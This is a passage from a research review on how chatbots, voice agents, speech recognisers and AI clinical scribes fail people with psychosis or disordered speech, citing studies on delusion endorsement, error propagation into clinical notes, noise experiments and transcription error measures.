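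The scoring slightly favoured ChatGPT, because the team used the more lenient rating when the two main raters differed by one step. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, says in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) that the test may also underestimate the problem because each conversation had only one message. OpenAI has since released newer models.

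Models responded worse to disorganised and grandiose prompts than to delusional ones, but the analysis was exploratory and the dataset has only 16 disorganised prompts. One possible reason is that a delusion contains a claim the model can question, whereas a disorganised message may not, so the model answers the most likely request it can find. The study cannot confirm this. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) explains that a good reply has to recognise the symptom, avoid reinforcing it, acknowledge the urgency and point to help, and that the research team has yet to rate these separately.

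Such messages are a small share of chatbot traffic but come from many people. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shen and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 560,000 people a week.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a delusion from that of distress. A language model played 30 fictional users, based on documented cases, in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each user appeared in two versions with the same course of distress, one with a delusion and one without.

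Fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusional content, compared with 41% from Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% from three smaller open-weight models. Open-weight models are attractive for speech products that handle private recordings because a company can run them on its own servers.

In most of the failures, the models had detected the user's distress. When asked to rate that distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final, most dangerous turns, with or without a delusion. Yet OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in 37.2% of those turns without a delusion and 8.3% with one. The more delusional premises a model had left unchallenged earlier in the conversation, the less likely it was to intervene.

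Asking models to assess distress did not reduce their endorsement of delusions. Endorsement clearly fell only when the prompt had them check for delusional beliefs and then draft advice on how to respond. But the check was unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that expressed only distress.

The commercial models look less reassuring when tested on real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replayed chat histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm and had each model write the next reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed delusion-related behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. These behaviours appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's scored replies, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The rates are high partly because the team chose conversations that had gone badly.

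Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe, and their replay leaves out the memory features of commercial chatbots.

### Tests in which the users speak in good sentences

Most of these tests define psychosis by what the person believes. The psychosis scenarios in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), for example, have a simulated user trust only the AI or present suspicion as a special gift, but not derail or invent words. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) includes a prompt with some features of manic speech. The speaker twice says it is the best day of their life and then announces a future in real estate, but the prompt is still easy to follow.

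Simulated patients also tend to be too orderly. *PSYCHE* (2025) used a language model to play psychiatric patients, and its manic patient was euphoric, lacked insight and gave long answers. But it did not spontaneously jump between ideas, invent words or choose words by their sound. It showed something like flight of ideas only when the interviewer asked it to keep talking about its thoughts. A developer who relies on simulated users could therefore declare a product safe for people in mania without testing it on manic speech.

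### Rating thought disorder from meaning and pauses

Some software is meant to detect and score disorganised speech. *Reading Between the Lines* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined measures of how well the sentences relate to each other and how long the speaker pauses.

The similarity scores described in the previous section measured how closely each sentence related to the one before it, to the average of the whole transcript, and to the average of everything said up to that point. The last comparison should catch a sentence that breaks away from a topic the speaker has already established. Pause lengths came from WhisperX, a version of Whisper that adds precise timestamps to its text. A statistical model then used these features to predict clinical ratings of thought disorder.

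The recordings were phone diaries by 140 people who hear voices, picture descriptions by 72 people with a first psychotic episode, and accounts of dreams by 43 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. Pauses alone predicted severity in all three sets. Combining them with meaning gave these results for the picture descriptions:

| Features used | Correlation with clinical rating | Chance of ranking a severe case above a milder one |
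|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 0.58 | 79% |
| Meaning and pauses | 0.65 | 84% |

Including pauses improved the prediction modestly, and with 72 people the gain could easily be smaller in another sample. But the raters scored the diaries and picture descriptions from transcripts, without hearing the recordings, so those scores did not reflect pauses. Pauses might have helped more if the raters had listened.

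Recognition errors can also distort the meaning scores. One of the team's methods uses the lowest similarity anywhere in the transcript, so a single wrongly transcribed sentence can determine the result. Chen and colleagues warn that errors can make speech look less coherent than it was, whereas Pandey and colleagues found that machine transcripts looked more coherent, so a clinic cannot apply a fixed correction. The team also dropped seven diaries because the machine transcripts had no interpretable content, but a clinic using such a tool would still need to assess those patients.

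The meaning of a pause varies between patients. *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech analysis from PANSS interview recordings* (Worthington, Efstathiadis and colleagues, 2025) analysed 825 symptom interviews with 212 people in a drug trial. Positive symptoms were associated with more speech, a faster rate and shorter pauses. Negative symptoms, such as saying little and showing little emotion, were associated with the reverse. A patient with both kinds of symptoms could therefore have pauses of ordinary length and appear healthy on that measure.

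### Classifiers that learn the recording

Worthington and colleagues measured timing but not the sound of the voice in their recordings, because the clinics had not standardised their equipment. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) show why that caution matters in *All I Hear is Noise?*. They trained classifiers on five widely used collections of clinical speech, using the full recording, only the first second, or only the parts in which a speech detector found no speech. A classifier that recognises a disorder by how people talk should do badly on the parts without speech.

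The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes and weighted by their size, from classifiers based on wav2vec 2.0.

| Collection | Classes to separate | Full recording | First second | No detected speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria or none | 87% | 75% | 90% |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression or none | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease or none | 74% | 54% | 46% |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease or none | 75% | 72% | 65% |
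| UCLASS | Place of recording (all speakers stutter) | 85% | 71% | 89% |

The clearest case is UCLASS, where the classifier could use the gaps between words to identify where a recording was made, so the room or equipment leaves a trace in the audio. If a hospital records its patients on the ward and its healthy volunteers in a laboratory, a classifier could separate the two groups by that trace and score very well without learning anything about illness. It might then fail on patients recorded elsewhere.

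The other results need more caution. About three-quarters of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 66%, not far below the 74%. TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. The speech detector may also have classed some faint or slurred speech as silence, so the "silent" parts may have contained real signs of dysarthria. On MDVR-KCL, these classifiers did much worse without speech, as they should.

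Despite these doubts, the collections are still poor benchmarks. In TORGO, 85% of the recordings have no detected speech in their first second, yet a classifier given only that second scored 91% after noise reduction. Chen and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem because it ranked patients by severity rather than separating them from healthy volunteers, though differences between recording conditions could still have affected its results.

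### When the voice should change the decision

A voice system should sometimes act differently on the same words, depending on the audio. Mangla built 183 scenarios to test this, such as a customer agreeing to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Each scenario keeps the words fixed while the audio changes, and a written rule or normal practice in that sector determines the right action. Mangla ran 28 systems that take audio directly and compared them with a cascade whose language model received only a Whisper transcript.

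When the audio showed a need for protection, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the cascade. They over-reacted to 12% of ordinary calls. Mangla also tested whether hearing the call changed the actions of the 23 systems that could also work from text more than it changed the cascade's. Only 11 passed, including one of the seven commercial real-time agents in that group.

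In many cases, the systems had identified the cue. Mangla asked 27 of them what they could hear:

| Caller's words | Voice | Right action | Systems that identified the voice cue | Of these, took the routine action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm alright, dear" | Slurred | Welfare check | 16 | 13 |
| "What happens next with my claim?" | Confused | Refer as a vulnerable customer | 8 | 8 |
| "My chest's been a bit tight" | Gasping | Send an ambulance | 14 | 5 |
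| "There's water everywhere" | Panicked | Emergency response | 25 | 3 |

The four best systems took the routine action on 6% of the calls where they had identified acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, and on 52% of those where they had identified quieter states, such as confusion, slurring or resignation. Mangla estimates that for these systems, perfect hearing would add only 4 percentage points to the score, while perfect decisions would add 28.

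On emotional calls where the scenario did not state the rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly 40% of the time. Adding a written description of the voice and an explicit rule raised this to 83%. The description came from the test's own script, whereas a real system would have to produce one from the audio. When Gemini wrote its own description, it often understated the emotion in the voice, for instance calling a sobbing caller "stressed and weary".

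A Gemini model approved most of the clips without a human check, although it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips that both judged. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) used human raters and similarly found that some voice agents rely largely on the transcript even when they have the audio. The researchers work for Hume AI, which sells voice technology, so they have a commercial interest in tests that reward attention to the voice.

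### Repairing incoherence, and mistaking a disorder for a state

A system can treat incoherent speech as ordinary talk, or make the opposite error and treat a motor or fluency disorder as a sign of confusion, distress or intoxication.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of the first error. Recognisers can turn odd speech into ordinary sentences, and ChatGPT replied worse to disorganised text than to delusional text. ChatGPT may have interpreted the disorganised messages as ordinary requests, but this has not been shown. Nobody seems to have sent disorganised speech through a recogniser and rated the chatbot's reply. The replies could be worse than those to typed prompts, because the recogniser may remove the words that would have helped the chatbot detect the disorder.

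The second error is supported almost entirely by argument, since none of these studies measures how often a voice agent mistakes dysarthria for drunkenness or a stuttering block for reluctance. The closest evidence is that Llama-3.1-8B tends to flag ordinary distress as delusional, but that finding involved typed text and no speech disorder.

There is good reason, however, to expect systems that respond to how a person sounds to misread disordered speech. In Mangla's test, a system scores better if it sends help when a slurred voice says "I'm alright, dear." A woman with cerebral palsy may sound like that on every call. The 12% over-reaction rate does not cover her, because Mangla measured it on calls with a neutral delivery. Ayllon and colleagues likewise test whether an agent notices hesitation when a user's words confirm an action, but a person who stutters may block on the word "yes"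 without hesitating about the decision.

Training systems to ignore slurring would create a different danger, because sudden slurring can be a sign of a stroke. The useful clue is whether the person's speech has changed. A carer who knows the speaker can tell at once, but an agent that hears only one call can't tell unless it asks or keeps a record of how the person normally speaks.

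## Experiments on errors carried from transcript to clinical note

An AI scribe can introduce errors when the recogniser turns speech into text and again when a language model turns the text into a note. In one controlled experiment on how these errors combine, background noise that added less than one word error per hundred words doubled the share of unsafe notes. The experiment did not include disordered speech, and nobody seems to have repeated it with speakers who have a speech disorder. The main scribe study that did include speech impairments checked only the transcripts, not the finished notes.

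### A fact has to survive two stages

Suppose the recogniser loses or garbles a given fact with probability a, and the language model omits or distorts a fact that reached it intact with probability b. If the two stages fail independently, the fact reaches the note correctly with probability

P = (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a and b are both 5%, P is about 90%, so a note on a consultation with 30 important facts would miss or misstate about three of them. The table varies the two rates. The rows that start at 30% represent a patient whose speech the recogniser handles badly, and the last row shows the same patient with a recogniser that makes half as many errors.

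| Recogniser's error rate (a) | Language model's error rate (b) | P | Correct facts out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90.3% | 27.1 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 92.6% | 27.8 |
| 30% | 5% | 66.5% | 20.0 |
| 30% | 2.5% | 68.3% | 20.5 |
| 15% | 5% | 80.8% | 24.2 |

For the second patient, halving the language model's errors preserves half a fact, while halving the recogniser's errors preserves about four facts. Upgrading only the language model behind a hospital's AI scribe would therefore do little for patients with disordered speech.

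The two stages are not really independent, because a language model can sometimes repair a recognition error from the rest of the conversation. If it does so with probability r, the formula becomes

P = (1 − a)(1 − b) + a × r

Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, planted errors in transcripts and found a recovery rate of 38.6%, because some information came up more than once in the conversation. At that recovery rate, the patient in the third row would keep about 23 facts instead of 20. Flipped negations and sound-alike medical terms were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them.

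That recovery rate is probably too high for disordered speech. Repetition helps only if the recogniser transcribes the fact correctly at least once, and a person with dysarthria tends to mispronounce a word the same way each time. The language model has a much better chance of recovering the fact if the doctor repeats the answer aloud ("So the pain started on Tuesday?").

The formula also counts a missing fact and a false one as the same loss, although they affect a reader very differently. A reader who sees a blank under "allergies" may ask about them, but a false entry of "no known allergies" gives the reader no reason to ask.

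Missing words can lead to false statements in a clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three medical students acted out consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. The student who played the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes, and two commercial AI scribes then wrote notes from the recordings.

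In one scene the patient said "I do not hear that well" in Spanish, and the interpreter left it out. One scribe's note reported ringing in the ear "with no other hearing problems". In another scene the interpreter left "black stools" out of the clinician's question, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied having them.

Of the 20 mistakes, 11 reached one scribe's notes and 12 reached the other's, although the correct version was always in the audio. Mistakes in the patient's words reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). The test was small, and interpreters and speech recognisers make different kinds of mistakes. But clinical notes routinely record which symptoms a patient denies, so a recogniser that drops a faint or slurred phrase could produce the same kind of false denial.

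### How often language models err on a clean transcript

Language models make mistakes in notes even when the transcript is accurate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes sentence by sentence against transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. A mistake counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

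| Type of mistake | Rate | Number | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note sentence with no support in the transcript | 1.47% | 191 of 12,999 | 84 |
| Relevant transcript sentence left out of the note | 3.45% | 1,712 of 49,590 | 286 |

These rates look low because they are per sentence. If the mistakes were evenly spread, about one note in five would contain a major invention and about two in three would contain a major omission. Of the invented sentences, 30% involved a negation, so a patient's "no" could be misreported in the second stage as well as the first.

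The 3.45% is also a poor estimate of b because consultations contain greetings and small talk that no note should include, which makes the rate look smaller. Latif and colleagues compared the facts in generated notes with those in notes written by clinicians. Across eight language models, omissions ranged from 8.5% to 24.0% and contradictions from 6.2% to 7.9%. A realistic b may therefore be well above the 5% in the table.

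Small changes to the prompt, which a buyer cannot see from outside the product, greatly affect how many errors the note contains. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. A more detailed prompt, which among other things told the model to include all important negations, cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. Asking the model to list the facts before writing the note raised major inventions to 25 and major omissions to 47.

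Commercial scribes make these mistakes too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 mock consultations through three such products and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and discarded the less important ones. That model and one from another company then tried to refute the rest, and a third model settled their disagreements. After these checks, 31.3% of the notes were judged to contain at least one important error. The errors were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented details of the patient's identity. Some notes on telephone consultations described a physical examination.

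In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the three products recorded it as given. Recordings with self-corrections were also among the hardest for the voice agents that Lin and colleagues tested.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instructions on a sample of the notes, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% under strict instructions to 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the instructions, the model found at least one error in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but a study that uses the same reviewer throughout can still show whether a change in the audio makes notes worse.

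### How much mishearing costs a note

One estimate suggests that recognition errors cause very few of the omissions in AI-drafted notes. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 real primary-care visits in the United States. They compared notes drafted by a language model with the notes in the patients' records, and had a second model find the cause of each missing fact. Garbled numbers, doses and names accounted for 0.8% of the missing facts. Nearly two-thirds of the missing facts were in the patient's chart or were examination findings that nobody had said aloud.

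The 0.8% is almost certainly too low, because the second model worked from the machine transcript without the recording. It could detect a garbled drug name, but if the recogniser had dropped a sentence or replaced a word with a plausible one, the transcript would show nothing wrong, and the model would probably treat the fact as never mentioned. The patients were also a general sample, so people with speech disorders would have been a small minority.

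Cohen and colleagues then deliberately corrupted public transcripts at a rate of 20% and measured completeness, the percentage of facts in a reference note that also appear in the generated note.

| Damage to the transcript | Completeness, US consultations | Completeness, UK mock consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 83.1% |
| Sound-alike errors in clinical terms | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Specific details replaced by vague references | 67.7% | 76.7% |
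| Whole turns removed | 61.3% | 75.9% |

Removing turns from the transcript did two to five times as much harm as sound-alike errors. This is a problem for people whose speech is often skipped by recognisers. Diaz-Asper and colleagues found that machine transcripts of phone calls with older people contained only about half the words. A language model cannot restore an answer that left no trace in the transcript.

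However, completeness understates the harm from sound-alike errors. One planted error changed "Losartan", a blood-pressure drug, to "Lorazepam", a sedative. The measure would count that as one missing fact, although the note now also names a drug the patient does not take.

Older measures are even less sensitive. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (2020) trained note-writing models on transcripts with simulated recognition errors. The best model's word-overlap score against the reference notes fell only from 56.4 with 10% errors to 55.9 with 30%. The model may have coped well with the errors, but this score would also barely change if a note lost the word "not".

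### Right words, wrong speaker

A scribe can also transcribe every word correctly but attribute some of the information to the wrong person, an error the two-stage formula leaves out. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, explains that a clinician's question may appear in the note as the patient's statement. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient or included symptoms that someone else in the room had described.

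This risk matters for people with aphasia or severe dysarthria, who often bring a relative to speak for them. Software that separates speakers is unreliable on some unfamiliar voices. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on simulated medical consultations between speakers with African accents. The programs missed or misattributed 31–58% of the speaking time, compared with 12–20% in general conversations. The medical result comes from only nine recordings, and it concerns accent rather than speech disorders.

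### The paired noise test

Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of the audio on the note. They used 272 simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours in all, in which clinicians interviewed actors playing patients with heart, lung, stomach, joint and skin complaints. Medical schools use this format for examinations, and the scripts include warning signs and allergies, so the researchers knew what a good note should contain.

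The researchers made several noisy copies of each recording. Some had steady background sound from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and others had people talking in the background. They used three noise levels, given as the ratio of speech to noise in decibels. The speech was about 32 times as powerful as the noise at 15 dB, ten times at 10 dB and about three times at 5 dB.

Every copy then went through the same recogniser (Whisper-large-v3) and language model (Qwen3), with the same prompt and no randomness. Any difference between the clean and noisy notes for a consultation must therefore have come from the change in the transcript. This is a paired design, in which each consultation serves as its own control.

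The team used GPT-5.2 to break each human transcript into separate facts, which physicians corrected. GPT-5.2 then scored each note from 1 to 5 against these facts. A score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe and meant the note had at least one error that could plausibly raise the patient's risk, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong number.

| Noise level | WER, steady noise | Unsafe notes, steady noise | Unsafe notes, background speech |
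|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 15 dB (mild) | 17.25% | 27.2% | 66.9% |
| 10 dB | 18.02% | 25.7% | 78.7% |
| 5 dB (strong) | 20.63% | 40.4% | 91.5% |

Mild steady noise raised the WER by only 0.71 points but doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74, a change that the WER alone would not have revealed. Background speech did far more damage, partly because the recogniser added words to the transcript, and at 5 dB the WER reached 54.7%.

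Errors in small words, such as negations, explain part of the result. The transcript got at least one clinically relevant negation wrong in 19.1% of the clean recordings and 39.7% of those with strong steady noise.

The 0.71 points is also a net figure. Noise can change which words the recogniser gets wrong without much changing the number of errors, so the two transcripts may differ more than their WERs indicate. This helps explain how mild steady noise produced about 273 new errors in the recorded facts for every 100 additional word errors.

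Some of those new errors probably occurred because even a harmless change to a transcript can lead the language model to pick out different facts. The researchers did not test harmless changes for comparison. But this instability alone should improve about as many notes as it worsens, so it is unlikely to explain why unsafe notes doubled.

Much of the harm did not show up in the urgency rating. With steady noise, the rating matched the one from the clean recording in more than 91% of consultations, even at 5 dB. A hospital that tested its scribe by checking whether it still rated urgent patients as urgent would have missed most of the unsafe notes.

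A language model graded the notes, and Fox and colleagues showed how much a count can depend on such a grader's standard. But the same grader scored the clean and noisy notes, so the doubling is more credible than the exact percentages, including the initial 13.6%. The test also covered only one recogniser and one language model.

### Four kinds of error

Jiang and colleagues describe four ways a small change in the transcript can mislead the language model. The lost "don't" in the rash example is one of them.

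| Type of error | Patient's words | Transcript with noise | Possible effect on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or flipped negation | "I don't see that larger circular rash" | "I see that larger circular rash" | Records a symptom the patient denied |
| Wrong number or unit | Breathless after "3 or 4 flights of stairs" | Breathless after "three or four steps" | Makes mild breathlessness look severe |
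| Wrong time | Intense pain for "the last two hours" | "the last two days" | Makes a sudden problem look less urgent |
| Added text | An ache in the right ankle | The ache, then "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." | Adds a symptom and a drug |

Each transcript on the right is plausible English, so a reader can't tell from the text that it contains an error. Disordered speech might also cause all four errors, since it can lead a recogniser to drop, replace or invent words.

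### Why noise is a poor substitute for a speech disorder

The experiment tested noise, not disordered speech, and its figures should not be read as estimates for patients with a speech disorder.

Noise affects both the doctor's and the patient's speech, whereas a speech disorder usually affects only the patient's. The doctor's questions would therefore reach the language model intact and give it useful context. But most of the new information is in the patient's answers, many of which are a single word.

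Noise also varies from moment to moment, so if a patient mentions a fact twice, the transcript may capture it correctly one of those times. A speech disorder, by contrast, is present throughout the recording.

An overall WER could hide the problem even more than in the noise test. Suppose a doctor speaks 60% of the words with a WER of 5%, and a patient with dysarthria speaks the other 40% with a WER of 30%. The WER for the whole consultation is 15%, lower than the 16.54% that Jiang and colleagues measured on clean recordings, even though the number of errors in the patient's speech equals almost a third of the words they said.

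### Making the note cite its evidence

Jiang and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not require retraining either model. It has three steps.

1. The language model drafts the record and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry.
2. A second pass by the same model checks the draft against the raw transcript. It may only remove unsupported content.
3. An ordinary program discards any quotation that does not appear exactly in the raw transcript. If a high-stakes entry has no quotation left, the program blanks it.

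They tested it only with the strongest noise. The share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech, but both remained far above the 13.6% for clean recordings.

The remedy is limited because it checks the note against the transcript, and the transcript may be wrong. Once the recogniser has dropped "don't", the transcript reads "I see that larger circular rash", and an exact quotation from it supports a false entry. The check is best at catching content that the language model added. Nabla's check of its notes has the same weakness.

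Leaving an entry blank is usually safer than guessing, but a patient whose speech the recogniser handles badly would probably get more blanks than other patients. The clinician would have to notice them and ask again.

The software can also ask the clinician about gaps. Cohen and colleagues let a language model ask up to five short questions about each draft, and a simulated clinician who knew the right answers replied. On the US consultations with whole turns removed, completeness rose from 61.3% to 65.9%. With sound-alike errors it rose only from 81.8% to 82.3%, presumably because a plausible wrong word doesn't prompt a question.

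In a separate analysis of the real visits, about 9% of 21,309 questions made the result worse. The most common cause was a question already answered in the draft or transcript, which led the model to rewrite correct text.

### An AI scribe tested on different speakers

*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a 2026 study of one AI scribe, comes closest to testing how a patient's way of speaking affects the clinical note. It varied the patient's personality, accent and speech impairment, but traced the effects through to the finished note only for personality and accent.

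To test the effect of patient personality, trained actors performed four primary-care scenarios in each of five styles, such as extraverted or anxious, for a total of 20 consultations. The researchers counted omissions, inaccuracies and invented statements in each note. Notes for extraverted patients had the most errors, with a median of 3.5, compared with 1.5 for conscientious patients. The differences were not statistically significant, but with four consultations per style, only a very large effect would have been significant.

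To test the effect of accents, the researchers generated the same consultations with different synthetic voices for the doctor and the patient. Neither speaker's accent significantly changed the number of errors, most of which were omissions. The voices were chosen to be intelligible, so the test provides little evidence about accents that are difficult for speech recognisers. Some transcripts of accented speech did contain errors at the ends of words, which affected negations such as "can't", where only the ending distinguishes it from "can".

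To test speech impairments, the researchers used public recordings of speakers with five conditions: cleft palate, vowel disorder, phonological impairment, articulation disorder and childhood apraxia of speech (difficulty planning the movements of speech). The recordings were not medical conversations, so the scribe produced transcripts but no notes, and the researchers measured the share of words it recognised correctly.

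Recognition was nearly perfect for cleft palate and vowel disorders. It was much worse for phonological impairment, and the difference was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since these speakers can pronounce several words the same way. Articulation disorder also caused many errors.

Cleft palate makes speech sound unusual to human listeners, so its good result suggests that the risk can't be judged reliably by ear. The result may also reflect the recordings used, because public examples of a condition can be clearer or milder than the speech of patients in a clinic.

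The study included no dysarthria, stuttering or aphasia, the conditions an adult clinic is most likely to see. It also cannot show whether a bad transcript leads to a bad note. The language model might correct many of the errors using the doctor's side of the conversation, or turn them into confident false statements. The missing experiment would put impaired speech into real or simulated consultations and check the resulting notes, as the researchers did for accents.

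### Language models that correct disordered transcripts

A language model can repair some errors while it writes a note, so developers have also tried using one to correct the transcript first. This works for mild and moderate dysarthria but not severe dysarthria.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Sonance*, built a system for Mandarin speakers with dysarthria who want to speak in meetings. Whisper transcribes the speech, the language model Qwen-Plus corrects the text, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. The team tested the correction step on ten speakers at each severity level.

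| Severity | WER before correction | WER after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| Moderate | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| Severe | 83.8% | 84.4% |

Correction removed about a third of the errors for mild dysarthria and a quarter for moderate. For severe dysarthria, the transcripts had too few correct words for the model to work from.

Twenty listeners also rated the spoken output for ten of the speakers. For the severe group, they gave it 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness but 1.2 for intelligibility, and it matched the speaker's meaning only 6% of the time. A listener in a meeting would notice that the words made no sense and could ask the speaker to repeat them. The reader of a clinical note is less likely to notice, because the summariser may keep only the coherent parts.

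A language model can do more to correct a transcript if it sees several guesses at what the speaker said. In *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues (2025) had Whisper produce 20 possible transcripts of each recording from the Speech Accessibility Project. A program picked five that differed from each other, and a language model trained for the task used them to write the final transcript.

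In one example, Whisper's top-ranked transcription was "My favorite play is the one that's set on Monday," and its second was the correct one, "My favorite pet is the one that sits on my lap." The language model correcting the transcript chose the second. With only the first, it would have had little evidence that the speaker meant a pet.

The corrector cut the average WER of an unadapted Whisper from 11.6% to 7.3% on the project's development recordings, but only from 14.5% to 13.6% on the hidden test set. It may have learned some of the project's shared prompts in training, which would not help with new sentences. Fine-tuning the recogniser on dysarthric speech gave a hidden-test WER of 13.0%, and adding the corrector lowered this only to 12.9%.

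Correction did not reduce the WER for single words, which was 63.1% with and without it. "Football" became "What law?" and "Birmingham" became "Lonnie Hill", because the system tended to output short phrases instead of isolated words. The sample had only 130 single words, but patients often answer questions like "Any chest pain?" with one word, which gives the model no surrounding sentence to use.

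Language models also introduce new errors when they correct text. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that a corrector working without the audio damaged many correct transcripts. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general-purpose model failed when simply asked to correct a transcript. Some outputs continued the speaker's sentence with invented text, and others repeated a word many times or were blank. When the transcript read "where is the nist hotel", the model replied that it could not answer the question.

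Fang and colleagues reduced these problems with three safeguards. The model first detects whether the sentence contains an error, then corrects any error in small steps, and then checks its own reasoning. If a check fails, the original text stays. With GPT-4o, this cut the error rate by up to 21% on Mandarin recordings and up to 11% on English ones.

Even so, the corrected English transcripts contained more inserted words, which nobody had said, than the originals. On the harder English recordings, with one recogniser setup, substituted words fell from 7.05% to 6.39% while inserted words rose from 0.90% to 1.26%, although the total error rate fell. These tests used typical speech, and the safeguards may work less well on disordered speech, where almost every sentence would contain something for the model to correct.

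The plain prompt also led the model to tidy up grammar, which would remove evidence from an assessment of aphasia or thought disorder.

Correction can also make the remaining errors harder to see. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* distinguishes obvious errors from those that are easy to miss. A dentist would check "The upper left K9 is measly angulated" because it is plainly wrong, but "upper left canine" in place of "upper right canine" reads normally and could lead a dentist to treat the wrong tooth. According to the study, clinicians may trust a transcript too much once a language model has made its grammar and formatting nearly perfect.

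Software can avoid part of this problem by keeping both the raw and the cleaned transcript. Jiang and colleagues tested a method in which the language model reasons from the cleaned transcript but must take its quotations from the raw one. A clinician who can open the raw transcript, and ideally the recording, may notice that a confidently worded sentence in the note came from a nonsensical passage.

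## Which error measures detect lost meaning

In the noise experiment, the number of unsafe notes doubled while word error rate (WER) barely changed, so developers need another way to tell harmful transcription errors from harmless ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, but most rank recognisers much as WER does and miss many of the same dangerous errors. Language models used to compare the two transcripts agree most closely with human judgements, but the main clinical test of this approach covered only 50 sentences and did not target disordered speech.

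### How the measures work

Every measure here compares the machine's transcript with a reference written or corrected by a person. WER and character error rate (CER) don't account for meaning, although CER gives partial credit for a nearly correct word, such as "tablet" for "tablets".

BERTScore accounts for meaning indirectly by comparing word vectors, as the coherence scores in the schizophrenia studies do, but its vectors also depend on the sentence around each word. It matches every word in one transcript with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Tobin, Li and colleagues (2022) tried it in *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* because WER is often so high for people with speech impairments that it no longer shows whether a recogniser is useful to them.

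BERTScore compares word vectors, which can be close even when the meanings differ. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, for "The project deadline is flexible" and "The project deadline is not flexible". In *SeMaScore* (Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar, 2024), "smoking" and "something" scored 0.98.

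SeMaScore, their alternative, lines up matching segments of the two transcripts and penalises differences in spelling as well as meaning:

segment score = similarity of the two vectors × (1 − share of characters wrong)

The final score is a weighted average in which segments closer to the meaning of the whole sentence count for more. In "I want to have a sandwich", for example, "sandwich" counts for more than "a". "Smoking" and "something" now score only 0.3.

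Sasindran and colleagues tested BERTScore and SeMaScore on 600 transcripts of dysarthric speakers from the TORGO collection. Two language specialists had sorted the transcripts by how much of the meaning survived. When a transcript's meaning was entirely different from what the speaker said, BERTScore still averaged 0.90. SeMaScore averaged 0.68, which is better, but a reader could still mistake that for the score of a tolerable transcript.

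SemScore combines three measures:

SemScore = 0.40 × inference + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × similarity of sound

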